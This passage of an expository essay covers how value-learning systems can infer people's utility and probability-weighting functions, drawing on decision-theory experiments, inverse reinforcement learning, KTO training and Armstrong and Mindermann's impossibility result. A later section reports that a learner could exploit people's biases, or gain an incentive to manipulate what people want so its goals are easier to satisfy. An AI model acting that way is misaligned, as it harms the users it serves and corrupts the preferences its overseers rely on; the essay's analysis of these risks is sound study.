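On the fourth view, a learner estimates a person's utility function u and weighting function w separately, and is also uncertain about whether w should affect the decision. An adviser who corrects the example person's choices and one who respects them both need u and w, and can start from the same estimates of them. They disagree only about whether to act on w. A learner that is unsure about this can collect more evidence, ask the person, or look for options that are good either way.

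A more accurate model of choice doesn't settle the disagreement. Exact estimates of a person's utility and probability weighting functions would let a learner predict their choices very well, but wouldn't show whether the weighting is a mistake or an attitude to risk.

### Acting while the question is open

A learner of this kind can keep two values for every gamble. An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $2,270 with the person's weights and $3,104 with the true probabilities. On either value, the learner should refuse an offer to buy the gamble for $2,000 and accept one for $3,500. It needs a view about w only for offers between $2,270 and $3,104. In the common ratio problem, the learner can pick the 20% chance of $4,000 without asking, but its choice between the sure $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 depends on w, because $3,000 lies between the gamble's two values.

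If the learner can't ask, it can compare the possible losses. Taking the $3,000 costs the person about $104 if the weighting is a mistake. Taking the gamble costs them about $730 if the weighting is part of what they want. The gamble therefore has the smaller expected loss only if the learner is at least 88% confident that the weighting is a mistake. This comparison isn't neutral, because it averages over the possibilities as expected utility does, and it treats a dollar lost if one view is right as equal to a dollar lost if the other is. Still, a learner may have a fairly clear choice even when far from sure which view is right.

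### Estimating u and w together

To estimate both functions from choices, the learner replaces expected utility in the Boltzmann model with rank-dependent utility. For two options A and B,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [V(A) − V(B)]))

where V(A) is the rank-dependent utility of A. The likelihood of a record of choices is the product of these probabilities, one for each choice the person made:

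L(u, w, β) = P(choice 1) × P(choice 2) × … × P(choice n)

If u is a power function and w has Tversky and Kahneman's form, the likelihood's parameters are the exponent of u, the γ of w, and β. The learner can search for the parameter values that make the observed choices most likely, or it can combine the likelihood with a prior, as in ordinary reward inference.

Unlike the expected utility version, this model can produce the common ratio effect. With u($3,000) set to 1 and β at 10, the example person takes the sure $3,000 about 90% of the time and the 20% chance of $4,000 about 61% of the time. The learner can tell u and w apart because the same u and w apply in every question, with u depending only on the prize and w only on its probability.

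Utility u and probability weighting w can be estimated separately only if the questions are varied enough. On gambles with a single prize above zero, different combinations of u and w explain the same preferences. The likelihood may still favour one combination, because the noise term depends on the size of V(A) − V(B), which differs between combinations, and because Tversky and Kahneman's formula rules out most other shapes for w. The separation then comes from the learner's assumptions about errors and curves, not from the person's preferences. Including gambles with two prizes above zero makes the estimate less dependent on those assumptions.

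A learner should also keep the whole range of plausible estimates, not only the best one. Estimates that fit the same choices, such as the exponents of 0.70 and 0.88, can lead to opposite decisions if an adviser corrects for distortions, which this learner hasn't ruled out.

### The tradeoff method

If the learner can choose its questions, it can use the tradeoff method to measure u without knowing w. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed this method in 1996.

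An interviewer describes two coin flips. The first pays $1,000 on heads and $500 on tails. The second pays nothing on tails, and the interviewer asks how much it would have to pay on heads to be as good as the first. The example person says $1,887. The interviewer then puts $1,887 in place of the $1,000 and asks again, and the person says $2,829. Two more rounds give $3,810 and $4,824.

Let W be the weight the person gives to the better half of a coin flip. The first two answers mean that

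W·u($1,887) + (1 − W)·u($0) = W·u($1,000) + (1 − W)·u($500)

W·u($2,829) + (1 − W)·u($0) = W·u($1,887) + (1 − W)·u($500)

Rearranging each equation gives

u($1,887) − u($1,000) = [(1 − W)/W] · [u($500) − u($0)]

u($2,829) − u($1,887) = [(1 − W)/W] · [u($500) − u($0)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the two steps add the same amount of utility whatever W is, and so does every later step. The first step is $887 and the fourth is just over $1,000, so each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. Only a power function with an exponent of 0.88 makes the steps equal in utility.

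Someone with the same utility function who didn't distort probabilities would answer $1,637 and $2,307, which also give an exponent of 0.88. The method works whether or not probability weights depend on how outcomes rank, the part of cumulative prospect theory that Bernheim and Sprenger challenged. In every question, both outcomes have a 50% chance and the heads prize is larger, so the weights cancel either way.

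Once the learner knows u, it can find the weight w gives to a probability by asking one more question. The person values an 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,270, so the weight of an 80% chance is u($2,270)/u($4,000), or 0.61. The learner can repeat this for any number of probabilities without assuming a formula for w.

The tradeoff method's main weakness is that each question depends on the previous answer. Suppose the person carelessly says $2,000 instead of $1,887 and then answers the next question perfectly, with $2,947. The two steps are now $1,000 and $947, and the implied exponent rises from 0.88 to about 1.11, as if the person valued each extra dollar more than the last. People who play for real money may also notice that a higher answer leads to better gambles in later rounds. A learner can reduce the damage from careless answers by adding tradeoff questions to the joint likelihood, which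 allows for noise.

### Learning from sequences of actions

Most value learners observe people driving or doing a job, rather than asking them about gambles. In these settings, each action affects what the person can do next. Economists have also long fitted models to such behaviour, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of this approach, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

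Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people maximise expected reward. Risk-sensitive versions began to relax that assumption around 2017. Majumdar and colleagues modelled the person as using a coherent risk metric, which means evaluating a plan by its average loss under the worst of a set of probability distributions. The set is large for a cautious person and contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral one. Singh and colleagues extended the approach to nested decisions in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017). Lazzati and Metelli point out that both groups used a simplified environment in which the same random events affect every action.

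Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Methods*, took more from prospect theory. They modelled a person who learns by trial and error and reacts to each result by comparing it with expectations. A curve determines how strongly the person reacts, and it can give shortfalls more weight. Their algorithm adjusts the curve until the model's behaviour matches the person's. They tested it on a simple grid and on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's prices and travel times. The journal version, *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), added a curve with better numerical properties near the reference point.

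Under Ratliff and Mazumdar's way of valuing an uncertain outcome, one distortion can easily look like another. In a simple version, the value of a coin flip for $100 is the amount z at which the possible gain, 100 − z, balances the possible loss, z. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and both otherwise count in proportion to their size, z is about $31. The flip is also worth about $31 to someone who has no loss aversion but gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.31. For each loss-aversion factor, some weighting function gives the same values for all gambles with two outcomes. Ratliff and Mazumdar note that their valuation can capture distorted probabilities when there are only two events. A learner that sees only two-outcome gambles therefore can't determine which distortion it has found.

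In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon, Biyik and colleagues gave a robot the full cumulative prospect theory model, with random error as in the Boltzmann model. They estimated the model's parameters with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly tries a small random change to the parameters, always accepting it if the result is more plausible and only sometimes accepting it otherwise. The parameter combinations it passes through form a sample of the plausible ones.

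In one of their tasks, a person and a robot arm built a tower of cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. In the laboratory, people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that modelled people as noisily maximising expected points predicted the unstable tower and kept reaching for the cup its partner wanted. The robot with the prospect theory model predicted the stable tower and stayed out of the way, and ten participants finished faster with it.

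Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, but their robot only had to predict what people would do and didn't try to change their minds. For prediction, it didn't matter whether people's caution was a mistake. A learner that only has to coordinate with people can leave that question open indefinitely.

The study provides less evidence about which distortion was at work. The standard weighting function gives a 20% chance extra weight, so the example person would build the unstable tower. Prospect theory therefore fits the participants' choices only with other parameter values. A person with square-root utility and no distortion would build the stable tower. The simpler robot had no utility curve, like the simpler learner in Tung and colleagues' comparison, so it could not represent that explanation. The researchers also fitted the model's six parameters to the share of people who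 chose each of the two towers, which is too little data to determine all six, even though the fitted model can reproduce the split. They warn that a robot with too little data could overfit.

### Why one environment is not enough

Lazzati and Metelli separate the task from the attitude to risk. A reward function r describes what each step contributes, and a utility function U applies to the total. The person follows the plan with the highest expected value of

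U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

where H is the number of steps. If U is a straight line, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If it curves, what the person has already earned can change what they do next, as with someone who takes a gamble only once they have €1,000. Earlier models of sequential behaviour could not represent this, because they let actions depend on the current situation but not on past rewards.

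To see whether people behave this way, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their laboratory to plan how they would play a game with five decisions and four levels. At each step, the player could stay put for a payment, give up the payment for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level, or take double the payment with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. The payment for staying put rose from €30 at the second level to €500 at the top. Participants said what they would do at various levels and stages, with various amounts already earned. Ten of the 15 changed their action depending on what they had earned.

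The sample is small and unusual, but even a handful of such people is a problem for models that ignore past rewards. But the finding doesn't show that the participants followed expected utility, because someone who judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point might also take more risks after winning.

Even when the model is right, watching someone in a single environment doesn't determine U. Suppose a person with nothing takes the sure €50 over an even chance of €150. Any power function with an exponent below about 0.63 explains that choice, so the exponent could be 0.2 or 0.6. If the larger prize rises to €300, a person with an exponent of 0.2 still takes the €50, while a person with 0.6 gambles. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a change in either the rewards or the probabilities can make two utility functions that fit the same behaviour perfectly recommend entirely different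 plans. A learner also can't safely imitate the person by picking any utility function that fits, because a plan that is nearly perfect for one can be poor for another.

Observing behavior in more environments narrows the possibilities for U. A learner that knew every optimal plan for every possible combination of rewards and probabilities could identify U exactly, as long as the environments had at least three states, two actions and two steps. This works for much the same reason as in the Cardiff and Bangkok example, with total rewards in place of holidays. No real learner has such complete data, and Lazzati and Metelli present the result as a possible remedy, not a practical method. They also assume the reward function r is known and leave the harder task of learning r and U together to future work.

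Lazzati and Metelli also compared how well different utility functions explained the 15 plans, by calculating how much of the best achievable expected utility each person gave up. The average loss was 28% with a linear function, 13% with a square-root function, and 22% with functions fitted to each person separately. They suggest that the individual functions did worse than the square root because people can't apply their attitude to single gambles to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this particular game. Another possible cause is that the individual functions came from the probability equivalence method, which gives distorted utilities if people weight probabilities. Two participants' plans fitted nearly every function equally well, which illustrates that behavior in one environment may reveal little about a person's utility function.

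The model assumes expected utility, with a utility function U and no probability weighting function w. If the example person played the game, the learner would attribute any effect of their probability weighting to U. More environments would eventually rule out every possible curve for U, and the learner could then at least infer that the model is missing something.

### Prospect theory in language-model training

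Developers of language models have also borrowed from prospect theory, but left out probability weighting. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method named after Kahneman and Tversky. Instead of comparisons between answers, it uses single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, which are cheaper to collect.

For each answer, the method calculates an implied reward, the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. It subtracts a reference point, roughly the average of this quantity over the model's own answers, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve that flattens for large gains and losses, like the value function v in prospect theory. Training moves desirable answers up the curve and undesirable ones down it. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Tversky and Kahneman's power function with a logistic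 curve because the power function made training numerically unstable.

They leave out w because people who judge an answer don't see the probability distribution it came from. This reasoning is sensible when the feedback is on finished answers, but it wouldn't hold for an assistant that learns from people's choices between risky investments or treatments.

KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of outputs, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, switching from DPO to KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 13.5 percentage points. Removing the reference point lowered the score by 4 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line lowered it by 11.5.

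These results show that the curve is useful in training, but they are weak evidence that it describes people. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose its parameters for their effect on benchmarks and did not estimate them from human choices. In prospect theory, losses count for more than gains. Here they count equally by default, and when the numbers of good and bad examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the good ones 1 to 1.5 times the total influence of the bad ones. They also offer an explanation for the results that has little to do with attitudes to risk. Because the curve is flat at both ends, the method largely ignores answers that seem too hard to learn from, many of which may be mislabeled.

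### What behaviour and simplicity cannot settle

Every method so far starts with assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns what they want into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases as well as their good sense. If π is the person's behaviour, the learner looks for a pair that satisfies

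p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so that lack of data can't be the problem. Even then, any reward function R is compatible with π, because for every R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. An AI that acts on a reward function inferred this way can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible plan.

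Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. The central result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and identify three pairs that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- the person wants nothing, and their planner just produces this behaviour;
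- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational;
- the person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no program for a pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The three pairs add only a few instructions to that program. A realistic account of a person has to add much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. It is therefore likely to be longer, and a learner that prefers short programs will reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but present it as a conjecture.

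They do prove that a realistic account is hardly simpler than one that reverses both the reward and the planner, since the reversal takes only a couple of extra instructions. If the example person likes money and picks the option with the highest rank-dependent value, the same choices fit someone who hates money and always picks the option they consider worst.

The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that no observation of behaviour could establish. The joint model of u and w makes several, namely that more money is better, that people tend to choose the option they value more, and that u stays the same from one question to the next. These assumptions exclude the person who hates money and allow the tradeoff method to recover u. Lazzati and Metelli's result about many environments similarly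 depends on assuming expected utility.

Few people would dispute assumptions such as that someone offered more money usually wants it, but these assumptions don't settle how to treat the probability weighting function w. On the second view, w is a defect in the planner, and on the third, it is part of what the person wants. Both views predict the same behaviour using the same two functions, so a learner can't choose between them by observing more behaviour or by preferring the simpler one. It needs a further assumption, such as that people's considered judgements about their own choices should settle whether w is a defect.

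People may be able to supply such assumptions themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that we constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that our judgements often agree, so we must share some assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare adding these assumptions to giving a learner a few labelled examples. One might be that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. Others could settle conflicts, for instance by ranking a person's moral values above their tastes. People agree less about choices under risk, and disagree even about which answers to the Allais problem are rational.

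Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet against Bob in a poker game. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but knowing her reasoning would let us tell them apart. Similarly, it might matter whether the example person misunderstood what an 80% chance is or thought about the gamble and disliked the risk. But working out what the processes in someone's head represent is much harder than reading the variable names in a program.

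### The danger of learning people's distortions

A learner that keeps w separate from u has a precise account of where a person's choices depart from expected utility, which others could use against that person. Gorman and Armstrong argue that an AI that has learned only what people value has to offer them something they value to achieve its goals, while one that has learned only their irrationalities has to exploit those instead.

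They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day from 1,000 and is rewarded whenever the user watches to the end. Each video has five features related to what users enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes a video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on the user. Only the first distance affects how much the user benefits. A close match is better for them than whatever else they would have done with the time, and a poor match is worse.

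A system that knew both the preferences and the weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. Users finished only 46% of the videos from a system that always picked the one closest to their preferences, but they scored about +3. Two other systems began with only the preferences or only the weaknesses. They kept people watching equally well, since the formula treats the two distances alike. The one that began with the preferences did less harm at first, but its recommendations got worse for users as it learned their weaknesses. The one that began with the weaknesses did the most harm at the start.

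Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. This counts against the fourth view, which requires the second approach. But the harm in their simulation came from combining knowledge of biases with the goal of keeping people watching. The result also depends partly on their stipulation of which features benefit users and which are mere tricks, a distinction that is in dispute for gambles.

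Suppose a seller knows that the example person will pay up to $399 for a 5% chance of $4,000, and charges $390. Using the true probabilities, the ticket is worth only about $133 to this person, so on the second view the seller has taken advantage of them. On the third view, they have bought something they wanted for less than it was worth to them. The trader who profits from the two-stage draw is a clearer case, because the person ends up worse off on either view. A learner that hasn't settled which view is right could recommend the 5% ticket without asking at prices below $133, and check with the person before recommending it at a higher price.

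Asking also has risks. Gorman and Armstrong cite work showing that a system that pursues its goals while still learning them can have an incentive to manipulate what it learns. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how an AI might give a small probability to the idea that whatever people choose after it has influenced them is what they really want. If those new wants are easy enough to satisfy, the AI may expect to do better by changing the person than by serving them as they are. Similarly, an adviser that earns more when the example person buys lottery tickets would have a reason to persuade them that their weighting is a considered attitude to risk. The learner's reward should therefore not depend on which answer the person gives.

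## Is the certainty effect a preference or a product of noise?

Someone who takes the sure $3,000 and later the 20% chance of $4,000 may have a special liking for certainty, or may have made a mistake in one of the two choices. If most of the common ratio effect is random error, the case for treating such violations as mistakes is much stronger than this example suggests.

### How noise can imitate the effect

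Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person takes the sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 on 80% of occasions. The odds are 4 to 1, so under the Boltzmann formula

β · [u($3,000) − 0.8u($4,000)] = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four:

β · [0.25u($3,000) − 0.2u($4,000)] = (ln 4)/4 ≈ 0.35

The person therefore takes the 25% chance of $3,000 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.35)), or about 59% of the time. Their utilities haven't changed, and they prefer the $3,000 option in both choices, but they make more mistakes when the options are closer in expected utility.

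If a large group of such people make each choice once and their errors are independent, 33% of them take the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, while only 12% make the opposite choices. An experimenter could easily conclude that these people give certainty special weight, although they depart from expected utility only through random error.

The bias reverses when most people prefer the gamble. Someone who takes the sure amount only 20% of the time would take its scaled-down version 41% of the time, so the reverse pattern would be more common.

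These figures depend on adding errors of the same typical size to the expected utility of every option, as the Boltzmann-rational model, the usual one in reward inference, does. Echenique and Tserenjigmid favour an alternative called random expected utility, in which the utilities themselves fluctuate. A person might value $4,000 at 1.2 times as much as $3,000 on one occasion and 1.3 times as much on another, but they always take the option with the higher expected utility at that moment. Dividing both probabilities by four can't change which option has the higher expected utility, so someone who took the sure $3,000 80% of the time would also take the 25% chance of $3,000 80% of the time. Under this model, a fall to 59% is a real violation of independence.

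One of their reasons is that additive noise can lead people to choose plainly worse options. With β at 10 and the example person's utilities, a Boltzmann-rational person offered a choice between a 1% chance of $3,000 and a 1% chance of $4,000 picks the smaller prize 49% of the time. Random expected utility has the opposite fault. It implies that people never make such a choice, but real people occasionally do.

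### What 143 experiments found

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed data from 39 articles, covering 143 experimental designs and 14,909 pairs of choices. The common ratio pattern significantly outnumbered its reverse in 85 designs (59%), there was no significant difference in 43 (30%), and the reverse was significantly more common in 15 (10%). Additive noise can produce the same imbalance, so the 59% doesn't measure how often a preference causes it.

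The factor by which experimenters scaled down the probabilities had the strongest influence on how many people showed the common ratio pattern. Lowering it by 0.1, for example from 0.35 to 0.25, raised their share by about 5 percentage points. Both explanations predict this, so it doesn't help decide between them. A lower factor brings the scaled-down options closer together, which makes errors more likely. Blavatskyy and colleagues note that theories with an inverted-S weighting function also imply a stronger effect when the factor is lower.

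Stating the gambles as simple probabilities, rather than as frequencies or draws in several stages, also raised the share by about 21 points. In one experiment, 137 people chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. In the simple format, 54 people showed the common ratio pattern and 2 showed the reverse. In a format meant to make the comparison more transparent, the numbers were 11 and 5. Neither a fixed attitude to probabilities nor noise of a fixed size would vary with the format.

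Larger hypothetical prizes made the pattern more common, while larger real prizes made it less common. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that people who have more to gain make fewer errors and behave more like expected utility maximisers. But the result for real prizes was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between experiments in the same country.

An earlier experiment by Blavatskyy, included in the review, shows how much the result depends on the size of the sure amount. The alternative was always a 75% chance of $40, and in the scaled-down choice both probabilities were a third as large. The table gives the number of people out of 93.

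| Sure amount | Took the sure amount | Took its scaled-down version | Common ratio pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | 85 | 77 | 14 | 6 |
| $30 | 67 | 81 | 9 | 23 |
| $25 | 39 | 52 | 19 | 32 |
| $20 | 24 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| $15 | 8 | 34 | 5 | 31 |

If everyone had similar utilities, additive noise would move each number in the second column towards half of the group, or about 46 people. This fits the results for $35 and $15 but not for $30, where a clear majority for the sure amount grew larger. Prospect theory with the usual weighting function doesn't fit the $30 result either, since it predicts a shift towards the gamble.

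### Valuations instead of choices

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking people for valuations. With the prizes used here, a participant would first state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the prize that, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, both answers must have a utility of 0.8u($4,000), so they should be equal. The example person would answer about $2,270 and $3,500. Noise makes individual answers too high or too low, but if the errors average zero, they cancel out over many answers, even when one question is noisier than the other.

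McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio preference in the valuations of 900 online participants. The same people also made ordinary choices, which showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect in individuals without that preference. Participants differed widely, though, and those whose valuations showed the effect were more likely to show it in their choices.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that errors in utility don't cancel out when people state their answers in dollars. For example, a person with square-root utility and no error would answer $2,560 to both questions. If their comparisons are off by 3 units of utility, equally often in each direction, the sure amount averages $2,569. In the other question, the prize counts for only a quarter of its utility, so its utility has to move by 12 units to offset the same error, and the answer averages $2,704. This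 person maximises expected utility apart from noise, but their average valuations show a common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that with suitable utilities and errors, the two averages could take any positive values.

The objection shows that comparing average valuations is a biased test, but it doesn't explain the 2024 result. For people with ordinary risk aversion, the bias would make the effect easier to find, yet McGranaghan and colleagues did not find it. They also compared how often each of a person's two answers was the larger, and the curvature of utility cannot distort that comparison. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that it can mislead if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

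In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) take a position between the two. They had 252 people value the same lotteries in four formats, and each format produced a different pattern of risk attitudes. When the chances of winning were low, people favoured riskier lotteries in one format that asked for amounts of money and safer ones in one that asked for probabilities. Shubatt and Yang argue that people's answers drift towards prices that are hard to compare with the lottery. Single valuations are therefore unreliable, but the difference between two valuations can still be informative if the comparisons are equally hard. The paired questions in the 2024 experiment meet their criterion.

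Their model also reproduces the inverted-S pattern in certainty equivalents without any probability weighting. This is a problem for a learner that estimates the weight of an 80% chance from one sure amount, as in the last step of the tradeoff method. Part of the 0.61 it finds could come from the difficulty of the question.

### Counting only reversed majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid return to choices but set a stricter standard. They count the common ratio effect only when a majority takes the sure amount and a majority rejects its scaled-down version. No single Boltzmann-rational person reverses their usual choice in this way, and the economists prove the same for many other kinds of noise.

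By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 data, each occurs 10% of the time.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of the gap to the choice of gambles. They simulated a person with mild probability weighting and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The person's preference reversed in only 383 (10.5%), all with a sure amount within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. Earlier experimenters had mostly tested combinations like these, while the 2024 experiment covered a wider range. A low rate of reversals is therefore compatible with a real preference. But the simulated person never showed the reverse effect, so this kind of probability weighting doesn't explain why the reverse effect was as common as the certainty effect in the 2024 data.

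The stricter standard also has a weakness when each person chooses only once. McGranaghan and colleagues (February 2026) point out that the majority choice in a group with mixed preferences can reverse even if every member has expected utility preferences. Suppose 60% of a group prefer the sure $3,000 and take it 90% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer the gamble and take the $3,000 only 1% of the time. Then 54% of the group's choices are for the sure $3,000. When the chances of winning are cut to a quarter for both options, additive noise lowers the share choosing the $3,000 option to 48%.

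Small reversals like this one prove little, but noise of this kind can't explain large ones. In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, 80% took the sure $3,000 and only 35% took the 25% chance of $3,000. If everyone were Boltzmann-rational, the second figure would be at least 56%, however much people differed in their utilities or in β.

A looser noise model could explain even the original result. If people need only choose their preferred option at least half the time, with any error rate in each choice, the share choosing the safer option could fall from 80% in the first problem to as low as 30% in the second. That would require the people who prefer the gamble to choose at random in the first problem and perfectly in the second, and everyone else to do the opposite. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that such a loose standard almost never detects violations of expected utility.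 They simulated 10,000 experiments on people who followed prospect theory, and only 3 counted as evidence against expected utility, compared with 9,727 under the reversed-majority standard.

### Evidence from response times

The difficulty with mixed groups disappears if the same person makes each choice many times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make 198 choices, facing each problem 11 times. One set of problems included a choice between 16 Swiss francs for sure and an 80% chance of 21, and another between a 25% chance of 16 and a 20% chance of 21. Choices were noisy, and in the problems used to test for the two effects, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

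The researchers also recorded how long each choice took, because people usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. How often someone chooses an option can misrepresent their preference if the noise is lopsided. Someone who slightly prefers the gamble could take the sure amount most of the time because of small errors, and take the gamble only the few times it seemed much better, which would make those few choices fast.

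The method therefore combines frequency with speed. Let p(x) be the share of occasions on which the person chose x, and F(x, t) the share of those choices that they made within time t. The data reveal a preference for x over y if

p(x)F(x, t) ≥ p(y)F(y, t) for every t

and the left side is strictly larger for at least one t. In other words, at no point on the clock has the person chosen y more often than x. When this condition holds, any model in the class that fits the data must give x the higher utility. The class covers any noise that averages zero, whatever its shape, as long as larger differences in utility lead to faster choices.

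The condition identified a preference in 89% of cases. The table covers students for whom it identified a preference in both versions of a common ratio problem.

| Set of gambles | Preferred the gamble to the sure amount | Preferred the gamble after scaling down |
|---|---|---|
| I | 9% | 61% |
| II | 12% | 65% |
| III | 14% | 52% |

At least 37% to 54% of these students, depending on the set, must have reversed their preference in the direction of the common ratio effect. The Allais pattern was weaker and appeared in only two of the three sets, with differences of about 15 and 18 points.

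This is the best evidence that additive noise is not the whole explanation, though it comes from a few gambles close to the classic ones. It also depends on the assumption that noise averages zero. If a format always pushed people towards the sure amount, that push would be counted as a preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have shown that the tendency is stable, but not whether the students would call it a mistake.

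### Away from the classic probabilities

According to McGranaghan and colleagues (2026), 48 of the 143 common ratio experiments used exactly Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities. In those experiments, the share of people showing the effect exceeded the share showing the reverse by 30 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the rest. For the Allais pattern, the difference was 17 points at Allais's probabilities and −3 points at other probabilities.

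Their new data suggest why the 2024 experiment found so little. The common ratio effect grew as the scaling factor fell, and it vanished when the factor was 0.5 or 0.8. The 2024 experiment had used factors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, while the new one went down to 0.1. The Allais pattern depended on the gamble's chance of winning, reversing when that chance was low, and hardly depended on the scaling factor.

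Leading theories fail here because people were attracted to mixtures of a sure amount and a gamble. Suppose the options are $27 for sure, a 90% chance of $35, or a mixture that gives a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35. Under expected utility, the mixture is never better than both the sure amount and the gamble. Yet participants were often more willing to give up the sure amount for a mixture than for the gamble, especially when the gamble was unlikely to pay off. McGranaghan and colleagues propose a model called upside potential, in which people weigh the total chance of winning something against how good the winnings would be. They built the model to explain these results, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

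The experiment also directly tests the Boltzmann-rational model. As the model predicts, noise affected choices between scaled-down options more than choices between the sure amount and the gamble. But the model also predicts that noise will affect the two halves of an Allais problem equally, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both. Instead, noise had more influence on the choice between the sure amount and the mixture. Expected utility with a single β therefore misdescribes people's errors as well as their preferences.

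### What the noise model decides for a learner

Suppose a learner observes that someone takes the sure $3,000 80% of the time and its scaled-down version 59% of the time. If the learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, it can fit these figures perfectly without any probability weighting. If it assumes random expected utility instead, the same figures are evidence of a certainty effect, and it will look for a weighting function to explain them. The learner could not determine which assumption is right from these two choices alone, however many times they were repeated. The noise model is therefore a substantive assumption about the person, although designers usually choose it for convenience.

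A learner that estimates u, w and β together has the same problem. It could fit several noise models and check whether its conclusions about w are the same under each. If they aren't, it needs answers to different questions.

If a value learner asks the simulated person from Echenique and Tserenjigmid's exercise about gambles picked at random, nearly 90% of the pairs will look consistent with expected utility, and the learner may settle for a simple model that gives biased utilities. If the learner asks only about classic gambles, it will see frequent reversals and may expect them in decisions where the certainty effect is weak or runs the other way.

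The design of the 2026 experiment could limit the bias when a learner observes only choices. McGranaghan and colleagues offered six sizes of the larger prize for each gamble. They chose three at which they expected most people to take the safer option and three at which they expected most to take the riskier one, so that noise would push the results in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. With this design, choices and valuations showed the same overall pattern. A learner could do the same for one person by asking about prizes above and below the size that makes the person indifferent, repeating some questions and recording response times. It should also use probabilities like those in the decisions it will later make.

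## Do people regard their own violations as mistakes?

The students in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' experiment had a stable preference for the sure amount, but someone can make the same mistake every time. Researchers can test whether people regard their choices as mistakes by showing them that the choices conflict with independence and seeing whether they change them. If most people do, a learner has a good reason to correct for the certainty effect. If they understand the conflict and keep their choices, the case for respecting those choices is stronger.

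### Savage's correction and the first tests

Leonard Savage, who had built his own version of expected utility theory, made the usual Allais choices when Allais put the problem to him in 1952. He later rewrote the options as a draw from 100 tickets, like the table in the first section, and set aside the tickets that paid the same under both options. With the prizes in that table, both choices then depend on whether he would rather have $1 million on all of the other 11 tickets, or $5 million on ten of them and nothing on one. Savage preferred the sure prize, so he decided that he had been wrong to take the 10% chance in the second choice. "I have corrected an error," he wrote in 1954, in a passage that *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes at the start.

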